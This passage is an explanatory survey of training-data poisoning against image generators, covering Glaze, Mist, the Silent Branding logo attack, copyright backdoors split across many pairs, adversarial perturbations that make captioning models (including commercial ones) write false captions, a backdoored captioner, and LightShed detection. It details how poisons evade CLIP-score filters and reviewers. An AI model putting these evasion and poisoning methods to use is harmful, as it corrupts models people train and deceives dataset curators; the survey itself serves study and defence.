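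A protected picture that passes the filter and enters a base model's training set would do little harm to common concepts, given the 800-sample result. But if only a few dozen captions in the dataset contain the artist's name, and most of the pictures with those captions are protected, the model could learn a distorted version of the artist's style. Nobody seems to have tested this.

CLIP-score filtering is mostly irrelevant to someone fine-tuning on one chosen artist. They can easily check 20 pictures from a portfolio by eye and caption each one accurately, which leaves no mismatched pairs to remove. Shan and colleagues' mimicry procedure has no CLIP-score filtering step. Missing or misleading text on the artist's website offers no protection, because the mimic replaces it.

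A filter that compares pictures with known untreated work by the same artist would be more useful to a mimic. Shan and colleagues trained an outlier detector on 20 originals to detect treated pictures. Its precision was below 65% and its recall below 53%, so it would have left many treated pictures in the training set. They also used CLIP to select the best results after fine-tuning. Out of 100 generated pictures, CLIP found at least one in the artist's genre only 4.3% of the time, and artists still judged nearly all of those to be unsuccessful imitations.

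### How the perturbations act during fine-tuning

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when a model learns a new word from perturbed images. The researchers used Mist's software to create two sets of perturbations, one attacking the denoising loss and the other the encoder. Across 101 concepts, images generated after training on clean images had an average similarity of 0.46 to the originals, measured by the vision model DINOv2. Training on images with either perturbation reduced this to 0.10.

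The damage occurs mainly at low and middle noise levels. Stable Diffusion learns by predicting the noise added to a latent. When the latent is almost entirely noise, the model can return its input, so the loss is close to zero and the model learns little. When there is almost no noise, the latent gives no useful information about the noise, and the model predicts roughly zero whatever the word means. Most learning about the new word therefore happens between these extremes, at levels below about 600 or 700 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Perturbations that attack the denoising loss concentrate there too, because the optimiser that computes them uses the same gradients.

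To test the timing explanation, the team trained only at noise levels of 600 and above. Similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.25 for the perturbation aimed at the denoising loss, but only to 0.12 for the one aimed at the encoder. The explanation therefore fits the denoising-loss perturbation much better than the encoder one. An encoder attack changes the latent before any noise is added, which may be why avoiding low noise levels helps so little against it.

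Styborski and colleagues also examined where in the picture the model learns. With clean images, training reduced the loss mainly on the object, not the background. With treated images, the loss fell by the same proportion inside and outside the object, so the new word came to represent the perturbation across the whole picture as well as the object. When they compressed the images, avoided low noise levels and excluded most of the background from the loss, average similarity returned to 0.46.

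Those experiments used objects such as toys and drink cans. An artist's style usually fills the whole canvas, so a mimic can't exclude the background in the same way, and the recovery might be less complete for paintings.

### Protection differs from one artwork to the next

Glaze's average success rate is a poor guide to how well it will protect a particular picture. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, treated 300 artworks with six protection methods at nine strengths, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with LoRA on one artwork at a time. The six included AdvDM and PhotoGuard, the sources of Mist's two terms, but not Glaze or Mist themselves. The same method at the same strength protected some artworks well and barely protected others. Results varied more between artworks than between repeated training runs on the same artwork, and artworks that were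 hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

The team set a threshold at which raters judged that about half of the generated pictures had lost the artist's style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork was protected with the same method and strength, at an average LPIPS distance of 0.15, 17.8% of all artworks and 48.4% of the quarter hardest to protect fell below the threshold on one measure of style similarity. That distance is three times Glaze's standard budget, but the comparison is rough because the methods differ.

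Kang and colleagues' tool, PATINA, runs one short trial on each artwork, predicts how well every method and strength would protect it, and chooses the weakest setting that should be enough. At the same average visibility, this cut the share of artworks below the threshold from 17.8% to 3.8%. PATINA can also warn artists before they post a piece if no available setting is likely to protect it.

Other recent comparisons also found that these perturbations can disrupt fine-tuning. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) tested several methods against DreamBooth on paintings and faces, and found that performance varied with the strength of the perturbation and the task. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) reports stronger protection than nine earlier methods on both paintings and faces. Its method trains a network to produce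 perturbations that remain effective as fine-tuning changes the model, which is where Mist's attack on the denoising loss was weakest.

### When a perturbation helps the person editing the picture

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that protecting an image can make edits match the prompt more closely. They gave original and treated pictures to an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a prompt describing a change, and scored how well each result matched the prompt. For 77.5% of photographs treated with PhotoGuard, the result matched a request for a new art style at least as well as the result from the untreated version, by a CLIP-based score. Random noise had a similar effect on ordinary edits. They suggest that a perturbation makes the latent noisier, and that the model fills noisy areas with content from the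 prompt.

The evidence is much weaker for Glaze and Mist. Treated paintings matched the prompt at least as well as untreated ones in 54% to 57% of cases, depending on the score used. About 50% would suggest no effect.

Tang and colleagues used a model without fine-tuning it and asked it to change each painting into an unrelated style. A result that follows the prompt more closely may help someone who wants to alter a particular painting. But someone copying the artist's style needs the model to learn that style from the pictures. Glaze and Mist try to prevent that learning, which this experiment didn't measure.

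## The Silent Branding Attack: adding content the caption does not mention

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a poison that anyone can see once they know where to look, whereas Nightshade, Glaze and Mist all try to keep their changes invisible. The attacker adds a small logo to many training pictures without changing the captions. A model fine-tuned on those pictures then includes the logo in the pictures it generates, although the prompts don't mention it.

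In the team's scenario, a company owner who wants exposure for a new logo adds it to the pictures in a high-quality dataset. The owner then uploads the dataset to Hugging Face or Civitai, where people share datasets and models. Someone downloads it to improve a text-to-image model, which starts putting the logo on backpacks and mugs. The same method could spread a hate symbol. The attacker here supplies the whole dataset, while the attacker in Shan and colleagues' work adds a few pairs to a web crawl.

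### Why the model learns the logo

Jang and colleagues first fine-tuned SD-XL on pictures of a toy in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. When they prompted the model for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in the image.

This happens because the denoiser is trained to predict a latent that contains the toy, but no word in the caption mentions the toy. The model therefore can't associate the toy with a particular word, and training lowers the loss by making the toy more likely whatever the caption says.

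To make the poisons, the attacker trains an image generator to draw the logo and has it lightly redraw each picture, which shows where a logo would plausibly appear. The generator then repaints only that spot, in the picture's own style. The method does not work on smooth scenes such as snowfields, so the team left out pictures on which it repeatedly failed. For the larger of their two datasets, they also favoured visually complex pictures.

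That dataset contained 3,000 pictures from a Midjourney collection, and the other contained 78 tarot cards in a single style. The main tests used eight invented logos. After fine-tuning SD-XL, the team generated 100 pictures from new prompts that didn't include the word "logo". An automatic detector then counted how many pictures showed the logo. People and GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, each agreed with 85% of the detector's positive detections.

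| Share of training pictures with the logo | Generated pictures with the logo, Midjourney data | Generated pictures with the logo, tarot data |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The logo appears in the output roughly half as often as in the training data. Concept sparsity doesn't help this attacker, because every picture without the logo counteracts the poison, whatever it shows. Poisoning a quarter of a 600-million-pair dataset would take 150 million pictures, so the attack threatens people who fine-tune on shared datasets much more than developers who train base models on the web.

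An attacker who targets a narrower set of prompts needs far fewer pictures. When the team put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5% of the dataset produced an inclusion rate of 48.5%. Adding "4K, high quality", a phrase many users type in their prompts, to the poisoned captions gave 45.5% at the same share. If these tests used the same 3,000 pictures, 5% is 150 pictures. At 1%, the rates fell to 8.5% for the backpacks and 6.5% for the added phrase.

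The attack doesn't depend on a particular image encoder. With every training picture poisoned, it also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, a newer transformer-based generator. The logo appeared in 24% of FLUX's pictures after training on the Midjourney data and in 34% after training on the tarot data. When the team fine-tuned another model on unfiltered pictures from a poisoned model, its pictures also contained the logo.

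### What people, GPT-4o and CLIP noticed

Jang and colleagues asked people to act as trainers choosing pictures for a dataset. The team warned them that some pictures might have been manipulated, then showed each person 25 poisoned pictures and 25 originals, one at a time. All 25 poisoned pictures contained the same logo, yet people flagged few of them as manipulated. GPT-4o, which judged each picture separately, flagged slightly more of them, but it flagged originals about as often. People and GPT-4o both easily spotted logos that the team had pasted on at random.

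The team measured how much the logo changed the match between picture and caption, and found a difference of 0.008 in both datasets, but they didn't run a CLIP-score filter. They also don't report the scores before and after. A drop of 0.008 would take a pair from 0.31 to 0.302, still well above LAION's cut-off of 0.28. A pair that started just above the cut-off could fail, but as Jang and colleagues point out, an attacker can choose pictures with high scores to begin with.

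Even the crudely pasted logos changed the CLIP score by only 0.015 in the Midjourney pictures and 0.010 in the tarot cards. The careful blending is therefore needed to get past people, but it makes little difference to the CLIP score.

A trainer would also learn little from testing the finished model with CLIP. Images from models trained on the poisoned Midjourney data had a CLIP score of 0.313 with their prompts, compared with 0.314 for models trained on the clean data.

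### Why an unmentioned extra costs so little

Suppose a photograph captioned "a backpack on a bench" has the CLIP vector (0.31, 0.95, 0) and the caption has the vector (1, 0, 0), which gives a score of 0.31. The attacker adds a small logo to the backpack's pocket. This moves the photograph's vector in a direction unrelated to the caption, to (0.31, 0.95, 0.2). The part that matches the caption is still 0.31, but the vector's length increases from 1 to about 1.02, so the score falls to 0.304.

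Replacing the backpack with a cat, as in a mislabelled pair, would reduce the matching part itself. The CLIP score therefore rises when a picture shows what the caption names, and extra content lowers it only by diluting the match.

If the extra adds an unrelated component of size e to a vector of length 1, then

new score = old score / √(1 + e²)

The loss is about 2% when e is 0.2 and 29% when e is 1. A 29% loss would lower the photograph's score from 0.31 to 0.22, below the cut-off. This fits with *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proves that in an idealised CLIP space the vector for a picture of two objects must be a mixture of the vectors for each object alone. A second object as prominent as the first would therefore noticeably weaken the match with a caption that names only one of them, so the attacker relies on the logo being small.

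CLIP's training also tends to keep e small. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that an image contains far more than its caption describes, and that the image encoder has no access to the caption. It therefore performs best when it encodes the most salient parts of the image, which captions usually name. They supported this explanation with experiments that varied how much the captions described while keeping the images the same. A caption for the backpack photograph would rarely mention a mark on the pocket, so training has done little to make CLIP encode one.

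An object's position also affects whether CLIP detects it. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP models on photographs of one object placed on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The models had to choose among four descriptions, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the version LAION used for filtering, correctly chose the description with both objects in 63% of cases when the smaller object was near the centre and 32% when it was off-centre. The larger ViT-L/14 scored 94% and 77%. In the models examined more closely, information about the off-centre object was still present inside the network but disappeared when the model combined its internal information into a single vector.

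Some logos do affect CLIP strongly. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, searched web data for graphics and text that CLIP associates with particular labels. Adding these to pictures, even at a small size, could change the label CLIP chose. Brown-coloured logos could make it more likely to choose "brown hair". But a tiny difference in score is enough to change which label comes first, whereas a filter compares one score with a fixed cut-off. Jang and colleagues' logos were also invented, so CLIP could not have learned such associations for them from the web. A famous logo, or one containing words, might change the score by more than 0.008, possibly upwards.

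A filter could instead measure how much of the picture the caption describes. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) defines one such measure, CLIP-Recall, which compares separate regions of the image with separate phrases of the caption. Such a filter would count the logo on the backpack as missing from the caption, along with the trees behind the bench and a passer-by's shoes. Web captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so a strict cut-off would discard many clean pairs.

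### What a visible poison gives away

Nightshade hides its change in the latent, whereas a Silent Branding picture shows a person the same thing the encoder encodes, such as a backpack with a logo. Hardening the encoder would not help, because it already encodes the picture correctly. But the logo has to be clear enough for the model to learn its details, so a detector can look for it too.

Re-captioning might also work better here than against Nightshade. If the new caption were "a backpack with a round red logo on a bench", the generator could learn to connect the logo with those words instead of adding it everywhere. Jang and colleagues didn't test this. The captioning model would have to mention a small mark that GPT-4o usually failed to flag, although describing a logo is easier than judging whether someone added it.

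Jang and colleagues also tried to adapt Nightshade to their purpose. They report that with one fixed target image, the model learned to reproduce that image, but with varied targets, the attack failed or badly degraded the output. Shan and colleagues, however, generated a new anchor image for every poison and reported high success rates. Jang and colleagues show examples but give no success rates, so their result is a reason for caution about Nightshade's reliability but not a measured failure to replicate.

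Creators could also use the method protectively, by embedding a watermark in their work. In the tarot test, about 40% of generated pictures carried the mark when all 78 training images did. An artist who marked a whole portfolio might therefore be able to show that someone had fine-tuned a model on it, even if the mark didn't prevent the copying.

### Spreading one copyrighted picture over many pairs

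*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who owns the copyright in a picture and wants a company's model to reproduce it, so as to sue the company. A copy detector would easily catch the picture itself in the training data, so the attacker divides it into about five elements and has an image generator paint a different scene around each one. Every caption names the element its picture contains. A prompt that lists all the elements then leads the trained model to put them back together.

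Both attacks use true captions. The other attack should be even less likely to trigger a CLIP-score filter, because its captions name the copied fragment, while Silent Branding's omit the logo.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an average of 118 poisoned pairs for each target picture, mixed with varying amounts of clean data. They counted a generated picture as infringing if a copy-detection model gave it a similarity above 0.5 to the original. With 5,000 clean pairs, 25% of the pictures generated from the trigger prompt were infringing by this measure, and the rate fell to 1.1% with 60,000 clean pairs. The lower rate may still be enough for this attacker, who can generate hundreds of pictures and needs only one or two as evidence.

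The title's claim that stronger models are easier to attack is based on tests of five versions of Stable Diffusion. With 10% of the data poisoned, the infringement rate on a set of Pokémon pictures rose from 9% for version 1.1 to 33% for version 1.4, then fell to 31% for version 1.5. The five versions are closely related, so the trend may not hold for other designs.

Wang and colleagues required the text and images to match, specifically to avoid filtering, and generated each scene from its caption. They did not run a CLIP-score filter, but they found that the poisoned pairs blended in with the clean ones on a two-dimensional map of the data. They also found that the poisoned picture closest to each original had an average similarity of about 0.44, below the threshold of 0.5.

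The second check is partly circular, because the method regenerates any poison that resembles the original too closely. The threshold is also less clear-cut than it seems. When the researchers tested it on a pair of pictures from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, the similarity was 0.47, which would not count as infringement under their own rule.

### Counting what recurs

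Jang and colleagues argue that only a filter that looks at many pictures together can stop their attack. In their tests, GPT-4o missed many poisoned pictures when it examined them one at a time. If it received several in one conversation and detected the logo in one, it then found the logo in the others. Joining four pictures into one image also worked often, but not always. The team shows examples of these results rather than detection rates. They acknowledge that using GPT-4o on so many pictures takes too much computation, and leave efficient methods to future work.

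Small groups are useful only when the poison is common. If a quarter of the pictures contain the logo, a random group of four has about a 26% chance of including it at least twice. If only 1% contain it, the chance is about 0.06%. Against the backpack version, a trainer could improve those odds by grouping pictures by the words in their captions.

A filter that needs less computation might divide each picture into regions, compute features for them and look for regions that recur in otherwise unrelated scenes. It would also find ordinary brand logos and photographers' watermarks, so someone would have to decide which repetitions were suspicious. Blending also makes the repetition harder to detect, because the same logo may be yellow in one picture and grey in another. Jang and colleagues' detector is given the logo to look for, yet it still misses heavily stylised versions and sometimes mistakes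 other shapes for the logo.

Wang and colleagues' poisons should be easier to find this way. With 118 pairs and about five elements, each element appears in roughly 24 pictures, and the generator paints around it instead of redrawing it. The phrase naming it also recurs in the captions. Li and colleagues' TraceGuard includes recurring text among its signals, so it suits this attack better than Silent Branding, whose captions never change. *CopyrightShield* (2024) proposes a defence specifically against copyright attacks of this kind. The defence detects poisoned samples, removes them and retrains the model.

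A trainer can also detect Silent Branding by inspecting the model's output. At the lowest share of poisoned pictures in the main Midjourney test, about one generated picture in ten contained the logo. A sample of 50 pictures from ordinary prompts would therefore include about five with the logo, and someone looking at them side by side might well notice the repetition. The trainer would already have paid for the fine-tuning by then, but fine-tuning on 3,000 pictures costs little.

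## Attacks on the models that write training captions

Many developers of image generators now use a vision-language model to write new captions instead of relying on the text that websites attach to pictures. Someone who posts a poisoned image-caption pair therefore controls only the image. Wu and colleagues showed that this can be enough, by altering images so that the developer's captioning model described them as something else.

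### Why developers replace web captions

*MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training text-to-image models, shows web captions beside new ones written by four vision-language models. It calls the web captions "often unreliable" because some miss the picture's content entirely and others describe something unrelated. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) argues that once architecture and computing power are roughly fixed, caption quality limits how good a generator can become.

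Wu and colleagues looked up how the developers of 13 generators obtained their captions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, both from 2022, used web text. In 2023, OpenAI reported that captions from a vision-language model had significantly improved DALL-E 3. Every later generator in the survey with documented training data also used such captions. Apart from OpenAI and Google, the developers all used publicly available captioning models. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) also uses training images captioned by a public model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and some of those images come from LAION. An attacker can download the same model and test pictures on it before posting them.

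Captioning models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VIVECaption* (2026) describes a model that named the wrong character, apparently because it treated background information in its instructions as part of the picture.

Re-captioning defeats ordinary mislabelled pairs, but it also helps attackers who can replace images but not captions, because they no longer need to find captions that already suit their purpose. Carlini and colleagues had to find such captions in LAION-400M when they simulated this kind of attack on a CLIP model, using images at web addresses they could have bought for a total of $1,000. Poisoning 1,000 images made the model misclassify the chosen image 60% of the time.

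If the trainer discards the web captions, the attacker doesn't need to find images with suitable ones. The attacker could then turn all of the roughly 41,000 LAION-400M images on cheap expired domains into dragon poisons, instead of only about 43, provided that the trainer doesn't check the images' fingerprints and the captioner makes the intended mistake.

### Making the captioner write "dog" for a cat

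Suppose the attacker again wants prompts for dogs to produce cats. The attacker chooses a cat photograph to post and a dog photograph as the target. An optimiser alters the cat photograph until the captioner's image encoder gives it features close to those of the dog photograph. In their main tests, Wu and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 16 steps on the 255-step scale.

A visitor to the website still sees a cat, and the text beside the picture can accurately describe it as one. The trainer downloads the picture, discards the text and runs the captioner, which writes "brown dog asleep on sofa" and so creates a mislabelled pair.

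Wu and colleagues counted a mislabelling as successful only if the new caption t met three conditions:

1. It contains the target concept, "dog".
2. It does not contain the destination concept, "cat".
3. Its CLIP score is higher with the dog photograph than with the cat photograph: score(dog photograph, t) > score(cat photograph, t).

The first two conditions check for exact words, after software has reduced nouns to their dictionary forms. The team added the third to deal with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", but a caption that says only "puppy" still fails because it must meet all three conditions. The third condition is more useful against a caption such as "a toy dog beside a sleeping kitten", which passes both word tests but may fit the cat photograph better.

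The team tested three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, each with its own image encoder. On average, the attack succeeded on 72% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 91% from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. Many LAION pictures show one object against a blank background, which probably leaves less room to hide a perturbation. Changing the captioner's instructions made little difference.

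The wrong captions were also specific. Their CLIP scores with the imitated photographs were 92% to 96% as high as the scores of the captions the captioners wrote for those photographs. A trainer who discards vague captions would therefore keep most of the wrong ones.

### From wrong captions to a damaged generator

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 12,500 pairs each to test whether the captions would damage a generator. The data included 125 poisons for each of 25 concepts. They used a CLIP classifier, as in the Nightshade tests, to check whether the generated pictures still showed the target concept.

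| Generator | Attack success rate with captioner-made pairs | With ordinary mislabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

The pictures often showed the destination concept clearly. For example, the prompt "cow" could produce sunflowers. The FLUX result also shows that mislabelled pairs can corrupt a transformer-based generator.

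Wu and colleagues suggest that their poisons are stronger than ordinary mislabelled pairs because the perturbation raises the training loss and so changes the model more. They measured higher losses on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the poisons outperformed mislabelled pairs. On SDXL and FLUX, the difference was one percentage point in either direction. With ten pictures for each of 25 concepts, that is two or three pictures, so there is no sign of a general advantage.

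Smaller doses also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The success rate was 58% with 25 poisons per concept, 82% with 50 and 89% with 100, compared with 9% for the clean model. Shan and colleagues needed 750 mislabelled pairs for about 85%, but Wu and colleagues' smaller update can explain most of the difference. Shan and colleagues' updates contained 100,000 clean pairs. Scaled down to an update of 12,500, 750 becomes about 94, which is close to Wu and colleagues' figures. The share of poison was also high, since 25 concepts with 125 poisons each make up a quarter of the data.

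In a test with a smaller share of poisons, Wu and colleagues trained one Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from scratch on about 500,000 image-caption pairs. These included 500 poisons for each of 25 concepts, or 0.1% of the data per concept. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

The fine-tuning tests used only poisons that had already misled the captioner. An attacker has to allow for failures, and at a mislabelling rate of 72% would need about 174 pictures to get 125 working poisons into the dataset.

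Later stages of training may also weaken the effect. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned from poisoned data to draw Donald Trump for prompts about a "joker". The researchers then trained it further with a reward model that scores pictures by human preference, and the false association gradually faded. All the generators they surveyed with public technical reports since August 2025 had gone through preference training. This reduces the threat somewhat, but the clean training in the example used many joker prompts, and a developer who doesn't know which concept is poisoned might use far fewer prompts about it.

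### Google's and Microsoft's captioners

An attacker can't compute a perturbation directly against a captioner that runs only on a company's servers. Wu and colleagues' standard poisons also worked less than 1% of the time on captioners they weren't made for. But perturbations computed against eight open image encoders at once misled LLaVA on 73% of pictures, BLIP-3 on 81% and CogVLM on 19%, although the team had used none of the three captioners to make them.

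The same approach misled Microsoft's Azure captioner on 42% of pictures and Google's Vertex captioner on 45%. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the pictures that had misled the captioners, paired with their false captions. The attack success rate at this stage was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "over 73%" against the commercial services, which refers to this second stage.

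An attacker could realistically select the pictures that work, because anyone can pay to use these services. Microsoft charged $0.60 per 1,000 captions and Google $1.50. With the team's limit of five queries per picture, finding 125 successful poisons would cost about $1 with Microsoft and $2 with Google. The poisons might still fail if the captioner changes before the trainer uses it.

The team reported the weakness to both companies. Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

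### The CLIP score of a wrong caption

After re-captioning, a trainer can still run a CLIP-score filter on the new pairs. In the running example, the filter compares the altered cat photograph with the false caption "brown dog asleep on sofa". The clean photograph scored 0.15 against that caption. If the perturbation changes the captioner's output but hardly moves the photograph's CLIP vector, the score stays near 0.15 and the filter discards the pair.

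A filter set to discard 5% of clean pairs caught all the poisons from Wu and colleagues' basic attack. That fits the attack's poor transfer to other captioners, since a perturbation specific to one encoder leaves other encoders able to recognise the cat.

An attacker who expects the filter can design the perturbation to mislead CLIP as well as the captioner. If the perturbation moves the photograph's vector to (0.95, 0, 0.31), the score rises to 0.29 and the pair passes a cut-off of 0.28. The picture still shows a cat, but CLIP and the captioner now make the same mistake. Against this kind of adaptive attack, the filter's recall fell from 100% to 6%, only slightly better than discarding 5% of pairs at random.

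The filter also caught only 13% of the poisons made for commercial captioners, although the team had not designed them to pass it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their optimisation method, which favours perturbations that work on models not used in the optimisation. The eight encoders they used came from OpenCLIP, a collection of open CLIP models, so the encoders' similarity to the filter's own is another likely reason.

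The adaptive captioner attack evades the CLIP-score filter better than Nightshade does, even though a person can plainly see that its captions are wrong. A filter that discarded 10% of clean pairs caught 47% of Nightshade's poisons.

### Other defences and what they cost

Simply saving the altered pictures as compressed JPEGs before captioning cut the basic attack's mislabelling rate to zero. An attacker who planned for compression raised the rate to 89%, and the poisons also withstood added noise and blurring. Poisons made for commercial captioners still had mislabelling rates of 70% to 83% after the three treatments.

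DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, was much more effective, cutting the adaptive attack's mislabelling rate to 1.7%. But it degraded clean pictures so much that the captioner described them less accurately, and the average CLIP score between the new captions and the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the dataset then scored below 0.2, a common cut-off according to Wu and colleagues. A generator trained on the purified pictures was noticeably worse.

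DiffPure took over 26 days to process 50,000 images on one Titan RTX graphics card, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, 600 million images would take about 7.5 million GPU hours, 50 times Shan and colleagues' estimate for training the first Stable Diffusion. Newer hardware would be faster, but the method looks practical only for small datasets or images already under suspicion.

A trainer can also use several captioners, as Nvidia did for its SANA generator, choosing among the candidate captions partly by CLIP score. Wu and colleagues copied the procedure with their three captioners. When they always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, the adaptive attack produced a wrong caption 99% of the time. The perturbation had raised the false caption's score, so the selection step favoured it over any correct ones.

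A more random choice of captioner lowered the mislabelling rate to 38%, close to what one would expect if the perturbation misled only one captioner in three, but the generator still failed to draw the target concept 60% of the time. Requiring the captioners to agree might work better than choosing among them, because an attacker would then need a picture that misleads them all in a similar way. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes TextAtlas5M, a dataset built by comparing the outputs of three captioners in this way, although the purpose is to improve quality.

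Companies that run commercial captioners could look for customers who submit many similar pictures. But existing detectors are designed for attacks that make thousands of queries per image, so an attack that makes only five may go unnoticed.

### Captioners in 2026

Newer vision-language models are still easy to mislead under some conditions. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 pictures to resemble other pictures in the models' representations, with the same limit of 16 steps per pixel. Their attack succeeded on 97% of pictures with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A version that never queried these models in advance succeeded on 93%, 81% and 64%. It also succeeded on 72% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* uses to caption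 training data.

These percentages aren't comparable with Wu and colleagues' 42% and 45%, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a looser test. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic judge scored the similarity between the captions of the altered and imitated pictures at 0.3 or higher. On GPT-5, 91% of the captions matched at least one of three keywords for the imitated picture, but only 22% matched all three. One matching keyword may be enough to poison "dog", provided that keyword is "dog" and the caption leaves out "cat". The researchers did not train a generator on the captions.

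Results also vary a lot between studies. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparison, M-Attack, an older method, succeeded on 96% of pictures with GPT-5 and 9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports M-Attack success rates of 66% on GPT-4.1 and 34% on GPT-5-mini. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found commercial models harder to mislead than open ones, but tested the commercial ones only with a strengthened version of each attack. A developer can't assume that because one model resists an attack, another will too, even if it is a smaller version of the same model.

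Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, looked for one pattern that works on any picture. Changing 7 of an image's 577 patches made the captioner BLIP write a chosen phrase 94% to 96% of the time. An attacker with such a pattern would not need to compute a new perturbation for every image. But the attack does not limit how much each pixel in those patches can change, which makes the changes easier to see, and a trainer could search for the repeated pattern. Parekh had full access to the model and tested only BLIP, which dates from 2022.

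An attacker might also tamper with the captioner. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoored vision-language model that writes whatever caption the attacker has encoded in a barely perceptible trigger. The attacker can choose new captions without retraining the model. A developer who downloads a captioner from an untrusted source would have to worry about tampering with the model as well as the pictures.

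*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests training on perturbed images and specially worded captioning instructions as defences, and finds that stronger perturbations still reduce performance. *PDA* (2026) breaks a caption into claims about details such as the main subject, the number of subjects and the setting. It then asks a vision-language model several questions about the picture to check each claim, and corrects claims that conflict with the answers. This can repair a caption with a few errors, but if the perturbation also fools the checking model, that model's answers will support the false caption.

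### Re-captioning against both kinds of poison

Nightshade and the captioner attack produce the same false association. Re-captioning leaves a Nightshade poison largely intact, but the captioner attack relies on re-captioning to create the poisoned pair in the first place.

| | Ordinary mislabelled pair | Nightshade pair | Captioner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | Cat | Dog | Cat |
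| Subject of the new caption | Cat | Dog | Dog |
| What the latent resembles | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Effect on "dog" after re-captioning | None | Poisoned | Poisoned |

A perfectly robust captioner would stop the captioner attack by writing "cat", but it would not stop Nightshade. Lee and colleagues' hardened image encoder can help against Nightshade but not against the captioner attack, where the picture shows a cat and its latent is already correct. A trainer who wants protection from both attacks therefore has to strengthen both the captioner and the generator's encoder.

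The captioner attack also depends less on the generator. A cat photograph with a dog caption does not have to transfer between generators, and one captioner that produces false captions can supply them to every developer who uses it. Poisons such as Nightshade are computed for one generator, but Shan and colleagues measured success rates above 70% after transfer, so Wu and colleagues' claim that these poisons probably have little effect on other generators is too strong.

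A trainer could keep the web caption as an extra check on the captioner. If the web caption is "our cat Minka" and the captioner writes "brown dog", the trainer could set the picture aside. An attacker could evade this check by leaving the web caption blank or writing "dog", and many clean pictures have web captions too poor for a useful comparison.

Scoring captions against the generator's latents might catch the captioner attack more easily than it would catch Nightshade, though the idea is untested. The captioner attack perturbs the image to fool a different encoder, so the latent of a cat image captioned as a dog should still clearly resemble a cat's and fit the caption badly.

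## LightShed: detecting and removing the perturbation

Filters that check captions miss many Nightshade pairs because the captions accurately describe the images. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, looks for the perturbation instead. Its developers treated pictures with public protection tools and trained a network on them to recognise and subtract the perturbation.

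### Learning what a tool adds

A trainer who runs Nightshade on the untreated photograph of the sleeping dog can subtract the original from the result to get the perturbation δ, pixel by pixel. The trainer can't do this with a Nightshade picture from the web, because the artist has kept the original. But a trainer who has made thousands of before-and-after pairs can train a network to estimate δ from the treated picture alone. One graphics card would make 10,000 training examples in about 11 days at the 94 seconds per image that Shan and colleagues needed.

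LightShed's network is an autoencoder whose encoder learns to suppress what the picture shows, while its decoder rebuilds only the perturbation. Write R(x) for the network's output on an image x. For a clean picture s and its treated version s + δ, a simple loss that would teach this task is

‖R(s + δ) − δ‖² + ‖R(s)‖²

The first term shrinks as the estimate approaches the true perturbation, and the second shrinks as the output for the untreated picture approaches a blank. LightShed's own loss is more elaborate, according to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), but it relies on the same kind of paired data.

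The method works only if the perturbations for different pictures have something in common. Nightshade computes a new one for every image, but always with the same objective, and the changes tend to follow the picture's edges and shading. Foerster said in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* that the perturbation looks different each time, "but it's still the same process that is applied".

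### From the estimate to a decision

To decide whether someone has treated an image, LightShed computes the Shannon entropy of R(x), which measures how varied the values in the output are:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of values in R(x) that equal k. A blank output has an entropy of 0. If 1% of the values are 1 and the rest are 0, the entropy is about 0.08. LightShed flags an image when the entropy exceeds a threshold. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma) gives the default threshold as about 0.07, so a faint pattern in 1% of the values would be enough to flag an image.

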